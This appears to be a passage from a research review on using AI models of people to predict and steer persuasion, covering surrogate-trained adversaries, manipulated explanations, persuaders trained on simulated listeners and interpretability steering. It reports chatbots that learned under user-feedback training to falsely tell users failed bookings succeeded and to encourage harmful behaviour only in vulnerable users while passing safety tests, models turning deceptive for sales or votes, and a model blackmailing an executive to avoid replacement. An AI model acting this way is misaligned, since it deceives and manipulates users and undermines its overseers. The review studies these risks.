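GPT-6 Astra's forecasts may still be too imprecise for choosing between messages. Half of them missed by more than 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split. Some of that error comes from noise in the experiments, but two versions of a campaign message might differ in effect by less than one point.

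A correlation measured on very different experiments can hide this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast equals the true effect plus an unrelated error. If true effects have a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between forecasts and effects is

*r* = σ / √(σ² + *s*²).

If a model's forecast errors have a standard deviation (*s*) of 2 points, the correlation (*r*) between its forecasts and the actual effects is 0.83 across experiments whose effects vary widely (σ = 3). Across similar messages, whose effects vary less (σ = 1), the same errors reduce *r* to 0.45. The drop would be smaller if the model made the same error about every version of a message, because shared errors don't affect the ranking.

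Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how well three language models predict the effects of messages and other interventions meant to change how people think and act on climate change. Their main data came from 59,508 people in 62 countries and covered 11 interventions. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to human data did. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, roughly twice as much as the regressions' estimates. The models' estimates were hardly more accurate in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic, with a correlation of 0.10 between the two kinds of error. The models were small and are now well behind the best ones, so the 9-point figure may be out of date, but realistic answers still aren't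 proof that a model estimates effects accurately.

The results also depended heavily on how Li and Ji worded the prompt. When they included real answers from similar people, all three models predicted individuals better, but their estimates of effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that used a psychological theory of values and beliefs improved those estimates in eight of the nine. Someone without experimental results to check against would probably have chosen the wrong prompt.

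Here too, actions were harder to predict than opinions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in one model's simulations. The model seems to have predicted much of what people would do from what they believed. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive content of some messages, the predicted effects on beliefs generally fell, as they should. The predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction, and removing the persuasive content from one message increased its predicted effect on action.

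Simulations also exaggerate effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on their participants, twins with interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and twins with only demographic facts by 8.2. The correlation between simulated and real effects was still about 0.9. Simulations that exaggerate every effect equally can still identify the best message, but five experiments are too few to establish how reliable that ranking is. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also has too few comparisons. Its simulated discussion groups matched the direction of the effect in real groups in five of six comparisons, but coin flips would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

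### Simulating people who reason badly

Language models can also be too rational to stand in for people. Peng and colleagues' twins displayed knowledge that their originals lacked, and richer data did nothing to correct the excessively rational play that Park and colleagues saw in the economic games. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, try to fix this by giving the model an equation for how a person changes their mind. One of their equations, in its simplest form for two possibilities, is

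new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α,

where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Imagine a juror who thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4, and who then hears evidence with a strength of 4. A Bayesian juror moves to 50%. One who underweights evidence (β = 0.5) moves only to 33%, and one who underweights the starting odds (α = 0.5) moves to 67%. A lawyer would want to know which of them is on the jury.

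Cheng and colleagues built their persuasion games from transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Large models could follow the equations when prompted, but small ones mostly couldn't. Training small models to follow them cut the error in simulated beliefs by 26.5% in settings they hadn't been trained on. The researchers then trained small models as persuaders. Models that practised on varied reasoners produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than models that practised only on Bayesian ones, including when the target was GPT-5-mini.

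All of the targets were simulated, so the lower error means the models followed a chosen equation more closely. Real jurors may follow none of the equations. A persuader would also have to find out which equation fits a given person, which the study does not cover.

### What would screening messages gain?

The value of an imperfect predictor depends on what someone does with it. The following calculation is illustrative. A campaign has *k* messages, uses a model to predict the effect of each, and sends the one with the highest prediction. If predictions and true effects follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, and the true effects have a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain over sending a message at random is

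gain ≈ *r* × σ × E[max of *k* standard normal draws].

The last term is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *k* predictions typically exceeds the average. For ten messages it is 1.54. With *r* = 0.4 and σ = 1 percentage point, the gain is 0.4 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.6 points. In an audience of a million, about 6,000 more people would be persuaded.

Weaker prediction reduces the gain in proportion, and extra messages make up for it only slowly:

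| Correlation *r* | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 points | 2.01 points | 2.59 points |
| 0.4 | 0.62 points | 1.00 points | 1.30 points |
| 0.2 | 0.31 points | 0.50 points | 0.65 points |
| 0.1 | 0.15 points | 0.25 points | 0.32 points |

A campaign whose predictor has *r* = 0.2 needs to choose from nearly 600 messages to gain as much as it would by choosing from ten with *r* = 0.4. The spread in the messages' effects (σ) matters even more. If σ falls from 1 point to 0.5 while the model's errors stay the same size, *r* falls too, so the gain shrinks by well over half.

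These gains are relative to choosing a message at random, which few campaigns do. If an experienced strategist's predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, switching to a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.4 would add only 0.15 points when choosing among ten messages. In the experiment that Lippert and colleagues used, GPT-4 had almost no advantage over a panel of experts, although it was much cheaper.

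A model can also be compared with a live trial. Suppose about half the audience agrees with the campaign, and the messages' true effects again have a standard deviation of one point. A model with *r* = 0.4 would then pick the best of ten messages as reliably as a trial that showed each message to about 480 people, or roughly 4,800 in total. The equivalent trial would need about 1,000 people in total at *r* = 0.2 and about 250 at *r* = 0.1. A large advertiser could run any of these trials in an afternoon.

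The calculation also assumes that the messages resemble those used to measure *r*. The real gain could be much smaller if an AI system writes thousands of messages to score well on the predictor, because some will score well only because of the predictor's errors.

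## Can a model of a person be used to train a system that steers the person?

Someone with a model of a person can use it to score finished messages, and also to train a second system. The second system practises on the model until it reliably gets the response they want, and they then use it on the person. The two clearest demonstrations that this can work on people involve simple games and advice from an AI. Researchers have also trained language models to persuade simulated listeners, but have mostly tested those models on other simulated listeners.

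### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their surrogates from small recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of past events. Each surrogate learned to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. The researchers then kept the surrogate fixed and used it to train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary tried out actions and adjusted itself to earn more reward, which it received when the surrogate behaved as the researchers wanted. Training it directly on people would have been impractical because it needed hundreds of thousands of training steps.

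In the first task, players chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face after a choice meant they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay out, with the goal of making players prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't give the target more rewards than the other square. But players never saw a reward on the square they hadn't chosen.

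The surrogate for this task learned from 484 people who had played without an adversary. When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. In simulations, the adversary tended to put rewards on the target when the player was about to look there, and on the other square when the player was about to look elsewhere. Like the saver who read the fund manager's letter, players saw only true information, but the adversary controlled which part of it they saw.

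The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. The adversary's surrogate was trained on data from 770 people. In the test, 139 people made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could change only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how a player was doing.

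The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could hand over any part of them. The experimenter tripled this amount and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. The surrogate learned from 232 people whose partner had repaid random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues then used the same surrogate and training method to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. The first, which 209 people played, earned significantly more than the random partner. It repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. The second, which 155 people played, left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random partner did.

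### How much of the effect carried over to people?

In the game with two squares, the surrogate chose the target 76.4% of the time, more often than people did. The share of the adversary's advantage that carried over from the surrogate to people was therefore

(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 0.76,

or about three quarters. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who took part in the test. Another likely reason is that the surrogate was an imperfect copy of human behaviour. In a trial run, they replaced people with artificial players that all followed one simple learning rule, which a surrogate can copy almost exactly. The adversary then got 73.8% against the surrogate and 73.4% against the artificial players, so 98% of its advantage carried over.

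They also tried each adversary on the wrong kind of player. The one trained for people got only 55.2% against the artificial learners, and the one trained for artificial learners got 58.1% against the surrogate for people. So most of the advantage depended on the surrogate resembling the player.

The surrogate may not have been worth building, since a rule written without one steered people about as well in the same game. The 484 players' data came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), who launched a competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find the best way of biasing choices in this game. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people are drawn to regular patterns, and wrote a rule that rewarded the target at predictable, slowly lengthening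 intervals. If a player tried the other square, the pattern stopped. The 262 people who played against this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with two neural networks.

The players who followed the pattern won no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares won more, averaging 28 rewards compared with 24.6 for the rest.

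The competition's organisers drew a different lesson from it. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that the approach based on quantitative models was the most successful, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the best schedule used CATIE, a computational model of how people make choices. The two lessons are probably compatible, because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for rules that reacted to each player. The CATIE schedule was apparently the best of the fixed ones, while the pattern rule, which reacted to players, beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. A model may therefore help someone who must plan everything in advance, but in this game a good psychological guess and live feedback did at least as well.

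### Altering an AI's explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied a situation closer to ordinary uses of AI. Each participant did one of four tasks, deciding whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. They judged 15 cases, each with a recommendation from an AI model and an explanation of it. The explanation scored every feature of the case, such as a person's age or a word in the text, by how much it had contributed to the recommendation. LIME and SHAP are two standard methods for producing such scores.

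Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people and trained a surrogate model for each task to predict what a person would decide, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The surrogates were right 65% to 79% of the time. Li and Yin then used them to find explanation scores that would make a chosen decision more likely. They left the recommendation unchanged and designed the altered scores to support it overall, so that the explanation wouldn't obviously contradict it. They did not need access to the AI model that made the recommendations.

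In the main experiment, 603 people saw ordinary explanations, 310 saw ones altered to make decisions less fair, and 276 saw ones altered to make decisions more accurate. The unfair version pushed people, for example, to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, or to expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people made each of two kinds of mistake about the two groups.

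| Task | Effect of the unfair version | Effect of the accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Larger gap in false positives | Higher accuracy |
| Reoffending | Larger gap in false positives | Higher accuracy |
| Biased text | Larger gap in false negatives | Higher accuracy |
| Toxic text | Borderline increase in the false-positive gap | No significant change |

A false positive here means, for instance, wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend, and a false negative means wrongly predicting that they won't. Every task showed some sign of unfairness, but only on one of the two measures. The lack of improvement on toxic texts may be because people already got more than 80% of them right.

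Randomly distorting the explanations would be unlikely to increase accuracy in three tasks, so the surrogates probably supplied useful information. It is unclear how much, because no group in the main experiment saw explanations distorted by hand. Li and Yin mention earlier research in which changes made by hand, such as hiding sensitive features, were enough to mislead people about whether to trust an AI.

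The participants' ratings gave little sign that they noticed anything wrong. The altered explanations scored about as well as the ordinary ones on qualities such as usefulness and transparency. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw the unfair version trusted the AI less than those who saw LIME explanations. But the survey didn't ask whether anyone had tampered with the explanations, and each person saw only one type, so they had nothing to compare it with. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people can't detect manipulation when they are looking for it. It is still relevant to practice, since someone using an AI at work would also usually see one explanation and have no reason to suspect it.

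### When training finds the surrogate's errors

In both demonstrations, the surrogates learned from people doing the same task, and the system that used them could change only a few things. In the game with two squares, the adversary had just four options before each choice: reward both squares, either one, or neither. A persuader who writes messages would lack this advantage, because a language model can produce an enormous variety of sentences, including many that no surrogate has learned about.

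A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a surrogate's score for a message is the message's true effect plus an unrelated error, both measured from their averages and following bell curves. If scores and true effects correlate at *r*, then on average

true effect = *r*² × score.

With *r* = 0.4, a message that scores 5 points above average would really be only 0.8 points better than average, and the other 4.2 points would be error. More searching will raise the score, but 84% of each increase will also be error.

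Training can make the problem worse, because the system may learn to exploit situations where the surrogate's errors are larger. Suppose a surrogate learned from conversations in which persuaders cited up to three statistics, and each statistic made the listener slightly more likely to agree. It might predict that thirty statistics would work ten times as well as three. A system that practised on this surrogate would learn to recite thirty statistics, but a real listener would stop listening. Dezfouli and colleagues warn of this "extrapolation error". To limit it, they used networks with at most ten units in the recurrent layer.

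Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, observed the problem in conversations with people, though they were training helpful assistants, not persuaders. They trained two copies of a small language model, each with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and the other was a language model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

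The first assistant's score with the role-playing user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In the study, 283 people each compared two of the three assistants on writing tasks over at least five turns. They preferred the first assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the simulated user trained on real messages to the untrained version 58.1% of the time, and to the first assistant 57.3% of the time.

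Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model to simulate the user produced a better assistant if the simulator had learned from human messages, but not if it was only role-playing. Their test was based on real conversations and involved no new human participants. A more capable role-playing model apparently writes more fluently without behaving more like a typical user. This suggests that records of real conversations could be more useful to a persuader than a better model.

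Other comparisons show some of what role-playing models get wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated customer were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Simulated customers were also uniformly polite, and often redirected the conversation where a real customer would complain. The paper calls this an "easy mode" for the system under test. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large difference between simulated and real behaviour across 24 simulators for coding and writing. A system trained to persuade only polite listeners may respond poorly to an angry one.

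### Persuaders trained on simulated listeners

Most work on training persuaders uses role-playing listeners of this kind. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small language models to argue for a claim against a listener played by another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. After each turn, the listener rated its agreement, and the persuader received a reward for any increase. The full system also listed likely objections to the claim and used a separate network to predict how strongly the listener held each one. On average, the better of their two persuaders shifted listeners' agreement by 24.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.5 points for GPT-4o, a much larger model.

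Han and colleagues also tested their persuaders on listeners that were not used in training. The table shows how many points each type of training added to the shift the same persuader achieved without training, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Persuader and training | Qwen2.5 (training listener) | Llama 3.1 (new listener) | Phi-4 (new listener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, practice only | +6.3 | +7.5 | −5.3 |
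| Qwen, full system | +10.8 | +5.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama, practice only | +9.0 | +9.8 | +9.4 |
| Llama, full system | +13.8 | +11.0 | +11.2 |

The Llama persuader's gains carried over well to both new listeners, but the Qwen persuader's gains did not. After practice alone, the Qwen persuader was less persuasive to Phi-4 than before, and even the full Qwen system gained almost nothing on Phi-4. It may have learned something that worked on some models but made it less persuasive to Phi-4. The score on the training listener did not predict this, since the full Qwen system had improved more on that listener than the Llama persuader did with practice alone.

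None of these arguments were tried on people. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged what the simulated listener believed by the end, and their judgments matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. Han and colleagues take this as support for using language models as listeners, but it shows only that the listener's ratings fitted its replies in the conversation, not that the arguments would persuade a person.

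According to GPT-4o's labels, the full Qwen system used more common ground, concessions and answers to expected objections than the untrained model, and less rhetoric and fewer social appeals. If these methods also worked on people, much of the result would count as persuasion through reasons the listener can inspect.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that a small model that practised on one listener model also became more persuasive to two others, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time. The persuaders that Cheng and colleagues trained on simulated jurors also faced only simulated targets. Success with several listener models shows that a persuader hasn't merely exploited a flaw in one of them, but it is weaker evidence about people, because language models learn from similar text and may share flaws, as the image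 classifiers in Dujmović and colleagues' experiment did. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), which also uses simulated users, acknowledges that such users can be biased, drift from their assigned behaviour and depend too much on the wording of the prompt.

Researchers have tested other forms of persuasion training on people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports how additional training and prompting affected persuasion in a study of 76,977 participants. The results are evidence about how persuasive a trained model can be, but they don't show that practice on a simulated listener makes a model persuasive.

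### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Researchers built the systems described so far to influence someone. A developer who only wants satisfied users could also end up with a manipulative system. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. They did not explicitly reward manipulation, but some users approved of harmful answers or couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing.

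In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot had begun with safety training and at first gave suitable advice, but within a few rounds of training on the users' feedback, it was encouraging them.

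Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the second setting exploitable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information in the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. In the main version, the background information suggested that the exploitable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that clue. No one designed this harmful personalisation, and it is hard to detect because a test on typical users would find almost nothing wrong. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

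The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the chatbot's encouragement of harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

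These findings show what training can do if exploitable users exist and leave recognisable clues. They can't show how many such users there are, because the researchers wrote the users' backgrounds and decided how they would respond. Williams and colleagues tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower in that study, but the models also had less opportunity to manipulate people, since a model usually knows much less about a paid evaluator than about a user who confides in it.

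In a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for sales, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models became more deceptive even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The increase in deception is better established than the increase in sales or votes, because a fact-checker can find false claims by reading the messages, but testing whether the messages work requires real customers and voters.

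## What does reading a model's internals add to persuasion?

Developers can train a model to persuade without knowing how it works inside. It takes more knowledge to make a model a better persuader by reading or changing its internal activity so that it learns more about its listener, chooses a better tactic or takes a more effective tone. Researchers have developed methods for all three, and another for finding which features of a text people respond to. These methods work on models, but much of the evidence doesn't extend to their effects on people.

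### What a model infers about its user

Chatbots adapt their answers to the person they are talking to, so they must represent something about that person. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for this "user model" in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, focusing on the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known trait. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained probes to predict the trait from the model's activity at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on held-out conversations.

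Chen and colleagues steered the model to answer as though the user were someone else. They asked 30 questions for each trait, and GPT-4 tried to match each of two answers to the setting that produced it. It succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when they steered with probes trained on the user's own message, but only 80% to 93% of the time with probes that were slightly better at reading traits. The probes that read a trait best are therefore not necessarily the best for changing behaviour. The changes could be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered direct and connecting flights, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

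The researchers also built a dashboard that showed users what the model had inferred about them, and tried it with 19 people. After six turns, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and at least 17 were in the "adult" category (18 to 64), so always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have averaged at least 82%. The dashboard had no information about the group's makeup, but we still can't learn much from the 78% figure about how well it could tell users apart.

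Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred their traits. This link would interest a persuader, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone became easier to convince.

A persuader might care more about a listener's mood than their age. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found separate representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Both seemed to track the emotion relevant at that moment rather than a lasting mood. The team also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion throughout a dialogue. When a character was hiding an emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76% of test cases. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it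 had probably learned quirks of the model-written dialogues. Any probe trained on role-play to detect something about people could have the same problem.

The tools have improved since the dashboard. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a compact representation of the user that researchers can read and overwrite, and reports that overwriting it changes models' behaviour much more than comparable steering does. However, a persuader may not need these tools to learn about a user. Chen and colleagues' reading probes depended on an unfinished sentence about the user's traits, which a persuader could simply let the model finish.

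### Following persuasion through a conversation

A salesperson who notices that a customer is wavering can change tactics. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tested whether probes could detect this kind of shift during a conversation. They ran transcripts through a small Llama 3.2 model and trained probes on its activity to estimate whether the persuader had succeeded, which appeal the persuader was using (logic, emotion or credibility), and how the listener scored on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each category.

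The researchers tested the probes on two collections of conversations. In one, language models played both the persuader and the listener. In the other, people tried to persuade other people to donate to charity. Those conversations had already taken place, and nobody used the probes to persuade anyone. Most attempts in each collection succeeded, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. This weakens the test on human conversations, because a probe could do well partly by distinguishing machine-written failures from human-written successes.

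The probes were most accurate near the middle of the human conversations, around when listeners tended to say whether they would donate. In the simulated conversations, the decision came in the last turn or two. The probe for success therefore seems mainly to have detected a decision the listener had just stated, which a persuader could also learn by reading the reply. It also made some simple errors. In one conversation that ended in a refusal, its estimate of success rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day.

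The personality probes gave an earlier, more useful warning. Very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism scores in the third to fifth turns identified a large share of the failures with few false alarms. The opposite scores did not identify successes. The probes may have been measuring irritation instead of personality, because a listener's agreeableness score fell even after a clarifying question.

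Jaipersaud and colleagues found that emotional appeals tended to be more common in conversations with extraverted listeners, and suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to them. But this correlation doesn't show whether the appeals worked. It is also a correlation between the outputs of two sets of probes, and none of the methods the researchers tried was consistently best at estimating personality.

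The probes detected successful persuasion about as well as prompting the same Llama model did. They matched GPT-4.1-nano's judgements of strategy more closely than the prompted Llama did, but it is unclear how much this matters, since GPT-4 and a human labeller agreed only weakly about strategies. The probes' main advantage was that they need almost no extra computation once a model has processed a conversation, whereas a prompt requires another run of the model. This might matter to a company with millions of simultaneous conversations, but not to someone targeting a single person.

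### Changing the persuader's tone

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a direction for a character trait. Given the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it).

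Adding the vector for sycophancy made two small open models flatter their users, and adding the one for "hallucination" made them invent facts. The researchers also experimented with politeness, humour and optimism. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work that made a vector for each end of each Big Five trait and combined them, so someone using the method could in principle set several traits at once.

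Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar with 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories for it, averaged the model's activity over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then steered Claude with these vectors as it answered people with implausible beliefs. Adding the vector for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made its answers more sycophantic, while subtracting it made them harsher. In one test, a user said their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude asked how many of the paintings had *not* come true. With a strong push towards "loving", it called the ability a gift and encouraged the user to paint happier scenes.

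Steering could also change the tactics Claude chose. In a fictional scenario, an earlier version of the model learned that an executive about to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

These experiments measured changes in a model's text and actions, but not the text's effect on readers. A reader might believe the flattering reply about the paintings or find it absurd. There is some reason to expect warmth to help a persuader. *I understand your perspective* cites research in which people were more likely to prefer AI answers that matched their own views, and sometimes chose flattering answers over correct ones. But people can like an answer without changing their minds because of it.

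The study, by Dönmez and Falenska, compared human and AI arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The researchers used classifiers to score each reply for nine social intentions, such as conveying knowledge, showing similarity or expressing trust. Among human replies, the ones that changed the poster's view had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity. Replies from three older models did less of both than the successful human replies, but nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with the phrase in the study's title.

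Crowdworkers nevertheless judged GPT-3.5's reply more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had actually changed it in 83 of 100 cases. The posters never saw GPT-3.5's replies, so the crowdworkers were guessing. Their preference was about the same whether the human reply relied on knowledge or on trust. The study shows that people expect this style of argument to work, but not that it does or that the expressions of trust are responsible.

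### Finding what moves readers

A persuader can also use interpretability to study the audience's reactions. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method called HypotheSAEs for finding out why some texts get a stronger response than others. Their best example uses headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The method has three steps:

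1. A language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and a sparse autoencoder splits these lists into features.
2. A regression picks the features that best predict which headline got more clicks.
3. GPT-4o reads headlines that activate a chosen feature to different degrees and describes what the feature responds to, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

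Each description is a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. To be useful, it has to capture what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues measure how well a feature or description separates winning from losing headlines with a score *S*, the difference in average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't. They prove that

*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ,

where δ is larger when the description fits the feature less well. The guarantee is weak in practice. Even if the description applies in 90% of the cases where the feature is active, and the reverse, δ is about 0.1 for a rare feature. Most of the headline effects they found were between 0.09 and 0.16, so testing the descriptions on new headlines matters more than the proof.

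Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses about headlines held up on headlines left out of the analysis, compared with one to five for three other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise, shock or embarrassing situations tended to get more clicks. Those that mentioned environmental issues or projects that helped a community, or asked the reader a direct question, tended to get fewer. Together, the hypotheses predicted which headline got more clicks with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

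This is the strongest evidence about people from any of the four methods, because the clicks came from real readers in randomised tests. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not individual features. A headline that mentions shock may also be vaguer or more personal than its rival, so adding the word "shocked" to a dull headline might do nothing. A click also doesn't show that the reader believed the article.

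*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for other variables when picking features. With data on who clicked, a persuader could use a similar approach to look for wording that attracts one group and repels another. The Upworthy archive has no information about individual readers, but a social media platform would have it.

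Sparse autoencoders may not be the best tool even for this job. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which language-model agents propose and test hypotheses, including some about headline clicks. It consistently found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs, and the two systems' computing needs grew at similar rates as the dataset got larger. HypotheSAEs is still much cheaper than some older methods. Movva and colleagues estimate that using it to analyse 200,000 restaurant reviews would cost about a dollar and take 20 minutes, while two of those methods would need more than $500 and 78 hours.

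### Do people share a model's weaknesses?

The shared-weakness route works only if people share a model's flaws. Flattery is the clearest shared weakness in this evidence. Research cited by Dönmez and Falenska found that, like people, preference models, which developers train to predict which answers people will like, sometimes favour flattering answers over correct ones. These models learn from people's choices, so they probably picked up the weakness from people. Someone who discovered it by studying a preference model would have learned nothing that those choices didn't already show.

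Models' reasoning errors match people's less reliably. Jaipersaud and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, whose title says that human-like intuitive behaviour and reasoning biases "emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT". A newer model can therefore lack a bias that people and older models share. Weaknesses found in an old model might match people's better than those found in a new one, but only testing people would show whether they do.

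Models also have tendencies that people lack. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, which Upworthy headlines it would click. It favoured questions, which in reality reduce clicks. Someone who assumed that people shared this preference would have written worse headlines. Jung and An also cite research in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who chose not to buy. The digital twins that Peng, Gui and colleagues tested lacked a tendency that people have, because they did not reproduce the preference for default options in a new situation.

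People and models may make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose two pupils write that 52 + 39 = 81. One forgot to carry the ten, and the other copied her answer. Someone could trick the first pupil into more mistakes by giving her more sums that involve carrying, but this would work on the second only while she could see the first pupil's page. Language models learn from text that contains many human mistakes, so they can reproduce a mistake without the mental process that caused it in people.

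Claude's representations of emotions are similar in structure to people's, but no common mechanism is known. The two main dimensions along which Claude's emotion vectors differ correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues say the mechanisms may still be quite different from those in the brain, and they expect a simple model of word meanings might show a similar arrangement. Fear and panic are close together in any system that has learned how people use those words, whether or not it reacts to danger as people do.

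For a convincing test, researchers would use an explanation of a model's error to predict an error that nobody had seen in people, and then look for it. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with adversarial images came close to this for vision, though the images had only a small effect. The equivalent for persuasion would be an argument designed from a model's internal activity that people found more convincing than an ordinary argument for the same claim.

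### Is this better than prompting or training?

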